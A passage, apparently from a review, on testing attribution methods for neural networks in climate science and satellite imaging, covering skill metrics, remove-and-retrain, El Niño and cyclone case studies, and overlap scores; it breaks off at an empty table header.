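For example, a robustness score of 0.03, against 0.30 for the random map, gives a skill of 1 − 0.03/0.30 = 0.9. Random numbers between 0 and 1 have a sparseness of about 0.33, so an explanation with a sparseness of 0.6 has a skill of (0.6 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.4. A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than random, and a negative value is worse than random.

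For most metrics, the team drew a new random map each time the calculation needed a new explanation. For the randomisation metric they kept the random map fixed, because new noise would get an almost perfect score. The fixed map represented a method that ignores the network entirely. Its correlation with itself is 1, so the skill of a real method is one minus the average correlation between its maps before and after the weights are disturbed. A skill of 0.58 therefore means that the average correlation was still 0.42.

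The table shows the results for the dense network, averaged over 50 explained maps.

| Property | Skill | Differences between methods |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 0.85 to 0.93 | Very small |
| Faithfulness | Up to about 0.6 | Highest for Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and the LRP z rule |
| Complexity (sparseness) | Up to 0.47 | Somewhat higher for attribution methods |
| Localisation | Low on both metrics | Highest for the alpha-1-beta-0 rule |
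| Randomisation, disturbed weights | 0.58 to 0.99 | Higher for sensitivity methods |
| Randomisation, another decade | 0.10 to 0.58 | Higher for methods that add noise |

The scores in the last row are low because neighbouring decades have similar temperature maps, so evidence for one decade is also evidence for the next. A second complexity metric, which uses entropy instead of the Gini index, was also uninformative because it gave every method's maps scores close to those of random numbers. The team attributes this to the large natural variability in climate data.

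### Why no method did best on everything

Attribution methods did better on faithfulness, and sensitivity methods did better on randomisation. Both differences follow largely from what the methods measure. Masking a grid point measures its contribution, so a faithfulness metric based on masking compares gradients with a quantity they were not designed to estimate. On the second faithfulness metric, which correlates the attributions of random sets of 40 grid points with the effect of masking them, the sensitivity methods had negative skill. Bommer and colleagues acknowledge that the metric's definition disadvantages these methods.

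The randomisation metric has the opposite bias. When the weights change, the temperature map stays the same, so Input×Gradient's explanations keep some of their structure, as in the El Niño example. The gradient has no such fixed component, and its greater noise also raises its score, for the reason Binder and colleagues gave. The apparent trade-off is therefore weak evidence that either family describes the network better, and stronger evidence that the two families measure different things, as they did in the Lorenz system.

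Other results depended on the network. On the convolutional network, robustness varied strongly between methods and was generally lower than on the dense one, and Deep SHAP did worse on several properties. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule had the best localisation on the dense network but the second worst on the convolutional network. The methods' relative strengths in faithfulness and randomisation were similar on both networks. A researcher who changes architecture should therefore recalculate at least robustness, complexity and localisation before relying on an earlier ranking.

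The composite rule gave the most robust explanations of the convolutional network, but was less faithful than the other attribution methods that do well on this property. It had clearly performed best on the synthetic circles and squares. The tasks and networks differ, so the results do not contradict each other, but they strengthen the suspicion that the composite rule did well on the shapes partly because its maps are smooth.

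Bommer and colleagues recommend that researchers first decide which properties matter for their problem and then choose the method that scores best on them. For their own task, they would choose the z rule, and they suggest adding a sensitivity method such as SmoothGrad. Choosing by score is more defensible than choosing by popularity. However, the error bars cover only variation between explained maps, so they do not show whether the ranking would stay the same if the network were retrained from a different random start.

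### How a wrong explanation can score well

Using several metrics together is much safer than using one, because a map that has nothing to do with the network can still score well on some of them. Suppose someone coloured in the North Atlantic box by hand and used that map to explain every prediction. The map would be perfectly robust because it never changes. Its sparseness would be about 0.96, because the box covers only about 4% of the grid points. It would also score perfectly on the second localisation metric, which takes as many top-ranked grid points as the region contains. However, it would fail the randomisation test, just as a map of new random noise for each prediction would fail the robustness test. Each metric also has a weakness that matters particularly in Earth science.

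*Robustness* is a valid test only if the right explanation changes smoothly. Higgs and colleagues object that many parts of the Earth system have thresholds or tipping points, near which a small change has a large effect. An unstable explanation may therefore be physically realistic. If a network has correctly learned the rain threshold from the earlier example, its gradient jumps from 0 at a humidity of 9.9 to 1 at 10.1, which gives a Lipschitz ratio of 1/0.2 = 5. A method that gave 0.5 at both points would have a perfect ratio of 0, even though both values are wrong.

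*Faithfulness* metrics require the researcher to mask only some grid points, which usually creates an off-manifold input. Outside the tropics, for example, large-scale winds are nearly in balance with the pressure pattern, so masking a low-pressure system but keeping the winds circling it gives the network a state that the atmosphere could not sustain. Higgs and colleagues suggest changing physically coherent groups of variables together instead.

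*Complexity* does not necessarily show whether an explanation is correct. A network could probably recognise warm decades fairly well by averaging the temperature over the whole globe. If it gave every grid point the same weight, the correct gradient map would be uniform, with a sparseness of 0 and a skill of about −0.5, which is worse than a random map's. A diffuse explanation is plausible for this task because global warming affects most of the planet.

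*Localisation* assumes that the researcher already knows which region matters. If an explanation does not highlight that region, the method may be unfaithful, the network may rely on something else, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong region. Bommer and colleagues suspect that the size or location of their box was unsuitable. A network that had found a real but unknown source of predictability would also score badly, so the score would not distinguish a discovery from an error. Overlap scores on labelled satellite images have a similar problem.

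The size of the box also limits the Top-K skill. The box contains about 600 grid points, but the top 10% of the map is 1,368 points. Even if every point in the box ranked in the top 10%, they would make up only about 44% of the top-ranked points, and the skill could not exceed about 0.41. The highest Top-K skill for either network was 0.33, which is less poor than it would be if the maximum were 1. But the second localisation metric does not have this limit, and the dense network's explanations scored low on it too.

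### Removing inputs and retraining

A further problem with masking is that a prediction may change merely because the altered map is unlike the network's training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in a large collection of photographs with a constant colour. A network trained on the original photographs was right 76.68% of the time on unaltered photographs, but only 0.5% of the time on altered ones. A new network trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the images was therefore still there, and the first network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on images like these.

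Their remedy is called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. The researcher ranks the inputs by attribution, replaces the highest-ranked ones in both the training and test data, trains a new network from scratch, and measures how far its accuracy falls. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each setting to allow for random differences between runs. A steep fall indicates that the replaced inputs contained information the network could not get from the remaining ones.

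They first checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, using a ranking that put the 12 useless inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed useless inputs, so the worst possible ranking looked fairly good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 useless inputs were gone, which correctly showed that the ranking was poor.

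In remove-and-retrain tests on photographs, the gradient, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking. Integrated Gradients had been among the most faithful methods in the climate comparison by Bommer and colleagues. The two studies used different data and networks, and they also measured different things. Bommer and colleagues measured whether changing certain inputs alters a given network's output, whereas remove-and-retrain measures how well a new network performs when trained without the information in those inputs.

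This difference matters most when inputs are redundant. Hooker and colleagues warn that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a piece of information is removed, and that the retrained network is not the one the explanation described. For example, a faithful explanation of the earlier network that computed 2X₁ attributes the whole output to the first of the two neighbouring grid points. If someone removes that point and retrains, the new network will use the second point and accuracy will hardly change, so the faithful explanation will seem to have failed.

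Redundancy of this kind appears in ocean data. *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks* (2022) reports an experiment with 220 summer sea-surface temperatures from across the Pacific as inputs. The researchers removed between 10% and 99% of the inputs, either in order of gradient-based importance or at random. After retraining, the order made little difference. Without retraining, the test greatly overstated the loss of skill, even when they had removed only a few inputs. Remove-and-retrain avoided that error here, but it could hardly distinguish the gradient-based ranking from a random one.

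Removing data can also add information. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024) explains that a retrained network can learn to recognise the shape of the removed area. If an explanation highlights every storm on a map and the researcher blanks out the highlighted points, the holes show where the storms were. ROAD fills the gaps by interpolation to make them harder to recognise, but *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both approaches remain biased by how blurry the explanations are. In a temperature field, for example, a network can recover scattered missing values from their neighbours, but it cannot recover a large missing patch this way. A blurred explanation can therefore cause a larger loss of accuracy than a sharp and equally faithful one.

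### Keeping the skill without finding the mechanism

Earth scientists also do the reverse, keeping the inputs with high attributions, discarding the rest and retraining. Kim, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Untangling the contribution of input parameters*, used LRP to explain a recurrent network's six-hourly forecasts of fine particle pollution in Seoul for the winters of 2015 to 2021. The network processes its inputs one time step at a time and improves the forecasts of a physical air-quality model.

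Recent time steps received about 80% of the total relevance, covering the last 12 to 30 hours for one-day forecasts and the last 24 to 42 hours for two-day forecasts. Kim and colleagues then retrained the network using only a subset of high-relevance variables, and its skill was comparable to the original's. The explanation was useful in practice because a network with fewer inputs is easier to run and maintain. The original developers had selected the variables by their correlation with observed pollution, but LRP ranked them in a different order.

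If a model retrained on a subset of its inputs keeps its skill, that subset is sufficient for a skilful forecast, and the discarded inputs are not needed as long as the others remain. This does not show that any particular input in the subset is necessary, because another subset might do just as well. Higgs and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they argue that retained skill confirms which inputs are necessary. They add that it does not confirm whether the attributions are physically realistic.

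For example, pollution tends to build up in stagnant air. Light winds and a shallow layer of mixed air near the ground often occur together in such weather, so a network could forecast pollution from either one. If LRP gave most of the relevance to the wind, a researcher could remove the depth of the mixed layer from the inputs, retrain, and find that the skill was unchanged. If the original network had relied on the depth instead, removing the wind could have given the same result. Either experiment would seem to confirm the explanation, but neither would show how much the pollution would change if the wind strengthened while the depth stayed the same.

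Retraining on random subsets of the same size would make the test more demanding. If those networks did equally well, the retained skill would not support the ranking. If they did much worse, the inputs selected with LRP would be unusually informative about pollution. But a variable can be informative without causing pollution, just as the sea temperature in the earlier example predicted the city's weather because the same wind affected both.

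## Comparison with known climate processes

Skill metrics cannot show whether a network uses the right physics, so Earth scientists usually apply an attribution method to its predictions of a phenomenon they already understand and check whether the resulting map highlights what it should. Higgs and colleagues find that most attribution studies rely on this kind of expert judgement to tell physical signals from artefacts of the method, and they warn that it can be subjective. A map may agree with what a scientist already believes without showing what the network did, and two competent experts may interpret it differently.

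### El Niño as a test case

Toms and colleagues chose El Niño recognition to check whether the explanation methods could recover well-known patterns before anyone applied them to unknown ones.

El Niño events differ in where the water warms most, and the heatmaps differed accordingly. LRP gave the most relevance to the eastern Pacific for a 1998 event that was strongest in the east, and to the central Pacific for a 1987 event centred farther west. In both cases, the network made little use of anomalies of similar size in the western Pacific that were not part of El Niño. Different hidden units must have been active in the two events, because the last step of the team's LRP does not use the temperature at each grid point and so could not simply have copied the warm patch.

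Toms and colleagues concluded that the network had correctly changed its focus. However, the eastern point they used to track this change is on the equator at 110°W, and the box that defines the Niño3.4 index ends at 120°W, so water at that point has no effect on the label. An expert who knew only the oceanography would have approved of the heatmap because it matches what is known about types of El Niño, but it does not match the rule that produced the labels.

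A linear method identified the phase in only 81.5% of months, against 100% for the network. The label is just the sign of an average over a box, so a linear formula that averaged the same box would classify nearly every month correctly. The team's linear method did worse because it compared each map with a global pattern, so temperatures far from the box also counted. The team's inference that the network's nonlinearity was important, probably because every El Niño is different, is plausible but doubtful.

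### Three maps that all make physical sense

In El Niño recognition, the correct region is known from the definition. When the right answer is less clear, several different attribution maps can all look reasonable. For example, a network built by Mamalakis and colleagues estimated a global mean temperature of 15.4 °C from a map of 2022, and its typical error on new simulations was only about 0.07 °C. Changing only the baseline produced different but reasonable-looking attribution maps for the same network and input.

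| Baseline | Question the map answers | Physical interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | Why 15.4 °C and not 0 °C? | The tropics and subtropics store heat from sunlight and the greenhouse effect |
| Average of 1850–1880 | What made 2022 warmer by 1.3 °C? | Warming over land and the midlatitude oceans is a reliable sign of global warming |
| The year 2025 | What made 2022 cooler by 0.3 °C? | The North Pacific and Southern Ocean were cooler; El Niño is natural variability and does not count |

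An expert who saw only one of these maps would have little reason to object to it. Higgs and colleagues call all three baselines physically defensible. But asking which regions matter for global temperature would produce three different answers, depending on the baseline. A map's plausibility does not show which question it applies to, so researchers have to choose a baseline that fits their question and report which one they used.

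Physical interpretation of an attribution map can be flexible. In the 1850–1880 map, the high latitudes received almost no attribution, although they had warmed strongly. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that temperatures there vary too much naturally for the network to use them as a reliable indicator of global warming.

This is a sensible idea. Suppose that for each degree of global warming, region A warms by 1 degree, with natural variations of 0.5 degrees, and region B warms by 3 degrees, with natural variations of 3 degrees. If the variations are independent, the best linear estimate of global warming gives each region a contribution proportional to

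(warming / natural variation)²,

which is 4 for A and 1 for B. Region A therefore receives 80% of the attribution even though it warms only a third as much.

If the Arctic had been prominent on the map, though, an expert could have pointed out that the Arctic is known to warm faster than the rest of the planet. Because either result could be readily explained, the comparison is a weak test. The team could strengthen it by using the 80 simulations to calculate the warming and natural variation at every grid point, then predicting the attributions before looking at the map. Even a successful prediction would show only that the network had found good indicators of global warming, not that those regions cause it.

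### Eleven El Niño events

Chen and colleagues give the fullest current procedure for judging a real forecasting network without a physical reference. After comparing four networks with an adjoint in their convection benchmark, they examined CTEFNet, an existing network that makes useful El Niño forecasts up to 20 months ahead. CTEFNet takes 12 months of maps of nine quantities, including sea-surface temperature and wind stress (the drag of the wind on the water), and predicts the Niño3.4 index for the next 24 months. It was trained on simulations by 18 climate models, and the researchers tested it on observation-based data from 1980 to 2021.

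They computed the gradient of the forecast index with respect to the input maps for 11 El Niño events in that period. For each event, they averaged the gradients over the months from November until the observed index fell to 0.5 or below. They then averaged over the events and applied four checks:

1. At each grid point, they tested whether the average sensitivity across the 11 events differed from zero, and kept only points that were significant at the 5% level. They used a t test for temperature and Hotelling's T² test, which handles two numbers at once, for the eastward and northward wind stress.
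2. They left out one event at a time and recalculated the average. The main patterns remained even without the very strong events of 1982–83, 1997–98 or 2015–16.
3. They changed the temperature and wind in three regions by realistic amounts, following the anomalies observed in each event, and ran the network again. The forecast index changed by nearly the amount that the gradient had predicted.
4. They compared the maps with processes that oceanographers already connect with El Niño.

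The table summarises the fourth check.

| Months before the target period | What raises the forecast index | Known process |
|---|---|---|
| From about 9 | Warmer water in the eastern tropical Pacific and westerly winds | Bjerknes feedback: warming weakens the trade winds, which lets more warm water move east |
| From about 9, more strongly at 6 to 3 | Cooler water in the tropical North Atlantic | Less rising air over the Atlantic changes the wind over the Pacific |
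| 6 to 3 | Cooler water in the eastern Indian Ocean | Indian Ocean Dipole, a seesaw in temperature between the east and west of that ocean |
| 2 to 1 | Cooler water across much of the Indian Ocean | Westerly winds over the western Pacific set off waves that carry warmth east |

Chen and colleagues describe this agreement as consistency with established dynamics rather than direct validation. They are right to make this distinction, because the first three checks provide almost no evidence of physical realism. A purely linear network would pass all three even if every weight were physically wrong. Its gradient is the same for every input, so every nonzero sensitivity would be significant, leaving out an event would change nothing, and the gradient would perfectly predict the effect of any change.

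The checks are still useful for a nonlinear network. The first two show that the average map does not depend on a few unusual events, and the third shows that the gradient is faithful for changes of realistic size. But the gradients for all 11 events come from the same trained network, so if it learned a bad sensitivity, the error can appear in all of them. Repeating the analysis with retrained networks would be a stronger test.

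The significance test also needs care because it is repeated at many grid points. At a 5% level, about one in 20 points with no true average sensitivity will appear significant by chance. Since neighbouring points are similar, these false positives may form patches that look like physical patterns.

The La Niña maps were broadly the reverse of the El Niño maps, but this does not necessarily add support. If the quantity explained was the strength of the cold event, even a linear network would produce this reversal. If it was the index itself, the reversal would be odd, because it would mean that warming the eastern Pacific lowered the predicted index.

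The evidence for physical realism therefore comes mainly from the comparison with known processes. That comparison is not fully independent of the network's training, because the climate models that supplied the training data already contain much of the physics in the table. The network could also have learned the models' errors. A better test would be to cool the tropical North Atlantic in one of these models, leave the rest of the initial state unchanged, and see whether the Pacific warms as CTEFNet predicts.

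### What agreement between methods can show

Researchers also commonly support an interpretation by applying several explanation methods. Higgs and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Ham and colleagues trained a network to predict the year's global mean temperature from maps of rainfall. The team masked one patch of the map at a time and recorded how the output changed. This method identified important regions that were consistent with those from SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Higgs and colleagues consider such agreement helpful because it can reduce the biases of any one method.

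Agreement between methods makes it less likely that the attribution map results from an error in one of them. But all three methods compare an input with a reference, so they can share an unsuitable one. In the global temperature example, Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP agreed almost perfectly under every baseline, so their agreement could not reveal that a baseline was unsuited to the question. Comparing more methods also cannot reveal that a network has learned a proxy if they all describe that network faithfully.

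Agreement can also depend on how detailed the question is. In *Evaluating the Trustworthiness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, Hoffman, Mazloff and colleagues (2025) trained a convolutional network to predict daily Arctic sea-ice motion from that day's wind and the previous day's ice speed and concentration. They compared three measures of importance: the variance each input explained in a linear regression, the loss of skill when they shuffled an input between days, and LRP averaged over forecasts for 219 places.

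All three ranked wind first, ice velocity second and ice concentration third when averaged over the Arctic. This fits earlier observations that local wind explains up to 70% of the variation in ice motion over short periods. However, the maps differed in where they showed wind to be important.

| Measure | Where wind is important |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | Most in the central Arctic, less near many coasts |
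| Shuffling inputs | More near coasts than in the central Arctic |
| LRP | Fairly evenly across the Arctic, and less than ice velocity at most places |

Earlier research supports the first pattern, because ice near coasts pushes against itself and the land, which weakens the effect of the wind. But the disagreement does not prove that the other two methods failed. Shuffling wind shows where forecasts lose skill, while LRP shows where the network gets the wind information it uses. A coastal forecast can lose skill because the network needs wind from somewhere else. Hoffman and colleagues note that LRP may have trouble dividing relevance between wind and ice velocity because the two are correlated.

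Together, the three results are good evidence that wind is the most useful input for these models, but poor evidence for any particular map of its influence. They also cannot show whether the models respond to wind in the right direction, because the team used the absolute value of LRP relevance and the other two measures have no sign. A network that always moved ice the wrong way in response to wind would make bad forecasts, but errors of direction in a few places might go unnoticed.

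Agreement between separately trained models is more informative than agreement between methods applied to one model. *How AI Is Changing Climate Science*, from the University of Virginia School of Data Science, describes a 2026 study led by Antonios Mamalakis of neural networks that forecast winter rain and snow in the United States. Nearly all of the networks relied most on the tropical Pacific. They agreed most during strong El Niño and La Niña years, when winter precipitation was also more predictable. Mamalakis calls this pattern "meta consensus" and considers it a good sign that the models have learned something physical.

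The pattern makes it unlikely that the result came from one unlucky training run. But networks trained on similar data can rely on the same proxy, and they would probably agree most when its signal was strong. A better test would be to find years when the proposed driver diverged from the variables that usually change with it, then check which of them the forecasts followed and which the observed winters followed.

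### Predictions made before seeing the map

All of these comparisons are vulnerable to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's beliefs and look harder for faults in evidence that does not. Researchers choose a heatmap's method, baseline, colour scale and the events to average, and they may stop adjusting these when the map looks right, even without intending to mislead. Higgs and colleagues stress that experts can reasonably disagree about a map. This also means that a determined expert can often find some mechanism to fit it.

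Comparing an attribution map with known climate processes is a stronger test if researchers state beforehand what the map should show. For El Niño, they could predict that cooler water in the tropical North Atlantic will raise the forecast six months ahead, and by how much more than cooler water in an unrelated region. This prediction would be wrong if the sign, place or timing were wrong, whereas a vague one such as "the map will highlight the tropical oceans" would be hard to refute.

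An attribution that matches a specific prediction is better evidence for the proposed mechanism than one that matches a vague prediction, because the specific prediction is more likely to fail if the network has learned only a proxy. Suppose a researcher initially considers it equally likely that the network has learned the mechanism or only a proxy. If a vague prediction would come true with a probability of 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.8 under the second, a match raises the probability of the mechanism from 0.5 to only 0.53. If a specific prediction would come true with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.05, a match raises it from 0.5 to 0.92.

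Guillaume-Castel, Li and Sobolowski (2026) came closer to such a test in *Explainable AI shows that a neural network learns extratropical cyclones*. Their network uses maps of wind and air pressure to predict whether western Norway will have heavy precipitation on the same day or any of the next six days. Most heavy precipitation there comes from cyclones that cross the North Atlantic, so the team's criterion was that areas of high relevance should coincide with cyclones found by a separate tracking algorithm.

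They examined all 840 days with heavy precipitation between 1979 and 2024, including those in the training data. For each forecast, they used LRP to find connected patches in which every grid point had at least 0.1% of the positive relevance. They ignored patches with less than 10% of the total relevance, and matched a patch to a cyclone if any part of the patch lay within 500 km of the cyclone's centre.

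| Days before the event | Forecasts matched to a cyclone |
|---|---|
| 0 | 93% |
| 1 | 86% |
| 2 | 72% |
| 3 | 54% |
| 4 | 37% |
| 5 | 30% |
| 6 | 34% |

The fall is physically reasonable because many of the cyclones had not yet formed several days before the event. The matched cyclones were also in plausible locations. On the day of the event, most were just off Norway. One or two days earlier, most were farther west in the Atlantic, and the number near North America was highest three days before the event.

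A high match rate is hard to interpret without an estimate of how often matches happen by chance. The tracking data contain about 17 low-pressure systems a day in the region of the maps, and circles of 500 km radius around them would cover very roughly 8% of its area. A relevance patch of the same radius could touch one of those circles by chance about a quarter of the time. The same-day match rate of 93% is far above this, but the rates of 30% to 37% at four to six days may not be. Guillaume-Castel and colleagues could measure the chance rate by matching each heatmap with cyclones from the same date in another year.

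Matches were negligible for cyclones over the Pacific, Asia and the tropics, where they should not matter. This is the study's best safeguard, because it helps to rule out the possibility that LRP simply highlighted large anomalies wherever they occurred. The matched cyclones were unusually deep, with a median central pressure of 969 hPa, against 997 hPa for all the systems, but a method that marked every deep cyclone would also have marked those in the North Pacific.

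The heatmaps also matched the structure of the storms. Relevance for pressure peaked at the centre, while relevance for wind peaked about 500 km away, mostly ahead of the storm and to the right of its path, where winds are often strongest. This match and the position of the cyclones at different lead times are together much better evidence than a single average map of the Atlantic.

Even so, the network could not have learned the whole mechanism. Heavy precipitation falls in western Norway when cyclones drive moist air up the mountains, but the network's inputs do not include humidity. It can only infer moisture from the wind and pressure patterns that usually accompany it. A dry storm with the same winds and pressure would produce the same forecast and the same heatmap.

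### A rival explanation for the other oceans

A prediction is most useful when a rival hypothesis predicts something else. In the El Niño study, cooler water in the Indian Ocean raised the forecast, and the team connected this with known effects on Pacific winds. A network could show the same sensitivity for a purely statistical reason. Suppose that the temperature anomalies in the Pacific and Indian Oceans are

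P = G + E, I = G,

where G is a brief fluctuation that all the tropical oceans share and E is the part due to El Niño, which lasts until the month of the forecast. The best way to estimate E is to calculate P − I. The network's sensitivity to the Indian Ocean would then be −1, even if cooling that ocean did nothing to the Pacific.

This rival explanation predicts that cooler water in any tropical ocean outside the Pacific will raise the forecast, with the signals appearing in no particular order. The established mechanisms predict signals in certain places and months, with matching changes in the wind. Chen and colleagues found that the Atlantic signal appeared about nine months ahead and the Indian Ocean signal only later, starting in the east, which somewhat favours the established mechanisms. The widespread signal in the Indian Ocean just before the peak fits either explanation. A climate-model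 experiment that cooled only the Indian Ocean would distinguish the two explanations more clearly, because the rival predicts no response in the Pacific.

### When a surprising map could count as a discovery

Experts who accept only attribution maps that agree with known physics cannot learn anything new from them, but if they also accept surprising maps because the network has passed tests on familiar problems, they may mistake errors for discoveries. A method that passes the El Niño recognition test with one network and baseline may fail with another. Learning new physics remains a strong ambition in the field, and *Expanding the Limits of Explainable AI Tools in Generating Physical Insights* (Mamalakis, Chapman and Mayer, 2025) includes it in its title.

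In the Arctic study, wind over land was, somewhat unexpectedly, relevant to the motion of ice offshore, both in the linear regression and in the LRP maps. Hoffman and colleagues recognised that the link might be real or spurious. They changed the wind at the locations of six research stations on land and found that the network's offshore forecasts changed too, with larger changes for stations close to the ice.

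This confirms that the network uses wind over land, but it does not show how that wind could move the ice. The team thinks the network probably uses land wind because weather systems are large, so the wind at a station indicates the wind over the sea. That would help anyone deciding where to put a weather station, but it would not be a new mechanism. Another possibility is that the ice itself carries forces from place to place. Earlier work suggests that ice moving together over distances of 75 to 300 km can affect motion at smaller scales.

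The two explanations lead to different predictions. If land winds matter only as an indicator, they should add little to a forecast that already includes accurate measurements of the wind over the ice. If the ice carries the force, the effect should weaken in summer, when there is more open water between the floes, and should not extend much beyond the distance over which the ice moves together. Researchers could test the first prediction on years excluded from the network's training data, and the second with a physical model of sea ice in which they change only the wind near the coast.

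Boge and Mosig argue that the outputs of explanation methods can help science when they are suitably embedded in a research process, and tests like these would do that. A surprising map becomes a candidate for discovery if it persists after retraining and with a suitable baseline, because it is then less likely to be an artefact. It counts as a discovery only when someone uses it to predict a new observation or experimental result that contradicts the known mechanisms, and the prediction comes true. The map helps researchers decide where to look, but by then most of the evidence comes from the observation or experiment.

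## Tests on satellite images

Networks that interpret satellite images usually label things that people can already see, so researchers can compare a heatmap with a map of where the forest or burned land actually is. This semantic comparison tests whether the heatmap highlights the pixels that show a forest, but not whether the network uses the radiative properties that make a forest look as it does. Leaves absorb red light for photosynthesis and scatter near-infrared light, so a forest is dark in the red band and bright in the near-infrared. A network that recognises forests by their texture instead of this contrast can still produce a heatmap that matches the labelled forest.

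Computer scientists developed most explanation methods for photographs. In *Opening the Black-Box*, Höhl, Obadic and colleagues (2024) describe how satellite images differ. They show the ground from above, one image can cover thousands of square kilometres, and many sensors record light outside the visible range or send out their own radar pulses. An object's size in pixels also depends on the image's resolution. A field 100 metres wide spans 10 pixels at 10-metre resolution and 200 at half-metre resolution.

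In an early comparison, *Evaluating explainable artificial intelligence methods for multi-label deep learning classification tasks*, Kakogeorgiou and Karantzalos (2021) tested ten methods on two large collections of satellite images, BigEarthNet and SEN12MS, in which each image could have several land-cover labels. They judged occlusion, GradCAM and LIME the most interpretable and reliable. LIME hides different combinations of image segments and fits a simple linear model to the resulting changes in the output. None of the three methods produced high-resolution maps, and occlusion and LIME needed a lot of computation.

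*Quantitative Analysis of Primary Attribution Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Mohan and Peeples, 2023) later made a similar comparison across several types of sensor data. But such evaluations were rare in applied work. According to *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025), only 16 of the roughly 200 publications Höhl and colleagues reviewed used metrics to evaluate their explanations. Most of the others relied on visual judgement.

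### Overlap with a labelled region

Klotz and colleagues tested five attribution methods and ten metrics on three collections of images. Two of the metrics measure how much an attribution overlaps with a labelled region. One of them, the Top-K score, is the proportion of top-ranked pixels that fall inside the region. Bommer and colleagues used the same score for their North Atlantic box.

A map of random numbers has an expected Top-K score equal to the fraction of the image that the labelled class covers. If a forest fills 90% of an image, a random map will score about 0.9, and if it fills the whole image, every map will score 1. The last column of the table converts the best method's score to the skill scale from the decade experiment, where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect.

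| Images | Average labels per image | Random map | Five methods | Skill of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGlobe (0.5 m resolution) | 1.7 | 0.59 | 0.62–0.74 | 0.37 |
| Five Billion Pixels (4 m) | 2.6 | 0.45 | 0.43–0.48 | 0.05 |
| BigEarthNet (10 m) | 3.0 | 0.47 | 0.48–0.50 | 0.06 |

On two of the three collections, the explanations overlapped with the labelled regions barely more than random numbers did. Inaccurate labels may be part of the reason. People annotated two of the collections by hand, but BigEarthNet's reference maps come from an existing land-cover product, and Klotz and colleagues warn that such maps can be wrong or out of date. The networks may also have used the surroundings. Ships usually appear on water, so a network can recognise a ship partly from the sea around it. A faithful heatmap would then extend beyond the ship and score lower.

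Klotz and colleagues also tested the metrics themselves. A reliable metric's score should barely change after a slight disturbance to the image or the network, but should change after one large enough to alter the prediction. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two overlap metrics ranked lowest in this test, at 0.51 and 0.52, and the local Lipschitz estimate of robustness ranked highest, at 0.79. Overlap scores stayed the same after small disturbances but often failed to change after large ones, which is unavoidable when one class fills the image. The test shows whether a metric reacts as expected, but not whether it favours correct explanations.

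A good overlap score can be misleading too. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) used noise in everyday photographs with outlined objects to measure how strongly each network relied on the object and on the background. The networks differed widely in this respect, but their heatmaps overlapped with the objects to a similar extent, so the overlap scores alone could not reveal which networks relied on the background.

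In *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation*, Ma, Yang and Townsend (2026) trained a segmentation network, which labels every pixel, to find burn scars in six-band satellite images. Their method divides the image into a grid of 64 cells. For each cell, it measures how much the output changes when it replaces every band there with an average value, then uses Shapley values to divide the change among the bands. They compared the most important tenth of the resulting map with the labelled scar using intersection over union, the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Their method scored 0.39, against 0.28 for Deep SHAP.

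That comparison between methods is fair because they all explained the same quantity, the network's burn score averaged over the labelled scar. But a segmentation network's output at a pixel depends, by design, mostly on nearby inputs, so some overlap with the scar was likely whatever the network had learned about fire. The highest possible overlap score also depends on the scar's size. If a scar covers 30% of the image, a map of the top 10% cannot score above 0.33.

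A better evaluation would report overlap separately from the effect of changing the highlighted pixels. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) does this for ordinary photographs. It measures how far confidence falls when the top-ranked pixels are removed and how much attribution lies outside the target. If much of the attribution lies outside the target and changing those pixels alters the output, the network is using context. If changing them has no effect, the explanation is probably wrong.

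### When a class fills the image

Removing pixels is less informative in satellite images than in photographs, because land cover repeats itself. In one example from Klotz and colleagues, a network gave agricultural land a probability of 0.90. Covering part of the fields with a black rectangle raised the probability to 0.99, and it was still 0.38 with most of the image blacked out. The remaining fields were enough for the network to recognise the class, and the black areas were unlike anything in its training data.

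LRP has a different problem with large classes because it divides a fixed total of relevance among the pixels. In one image of farmland and a smaller built-up area, the network was about equally confident of both classes, but the highest relevance of any pixel was 0.18 in the map for built-up land and only 0.02 in the map for farmland. A reader who compared the two maps on the same colour scale might wrongly conclude that the network had hardly used the farmland.

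Uniform landscapes also make it hard to judge explanations of foundation models, which are large networks that researchers train once and adapt to many tasks. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) examines SatCLIP, which learns to match satellite images with their locations. SatCLIP's heatmaps emphasised rivers and the edges of water in rainforests, and roads and waterways in cities, but were difficult to interpret over deserts. The paper infers that heatmaps are less reliable for uniform land cover, but a faithful map of a uniform desert might also have no distinct features. The clearer maps may not be more faithful, because rivers and roads have sharp edges, which some methods highlight regardless of what the network has learned.

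### A background that reveals the answer

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but has no real connection with it. Attribution is easiest to test on a network with a known shortcut, because a faithful explanation should reveal it. MSTAR, a widely used set of airborne radar images, contains one. It shows ten types of military vehicle in grassy fields. The grass has nothing to do with the type of vehicle, but the training and test images were taken under such similar conditions that each type has a characteristic background in both. Earlier researchers had removed the vehicles from the images and found that networks could still identify the type more accurately than chance.

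Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much networks relied on this shortcut. They divided each image into three inputs: the vehicle, its radar shadow and the background. This gave only eight combinations to run through the network, so they could calculate Shapley values exactly. They filled absent regions with weak random noise. The table gives each region's share of the total for four of the eight networks they tested.

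| Network | Background | Vehicle | Shadow | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
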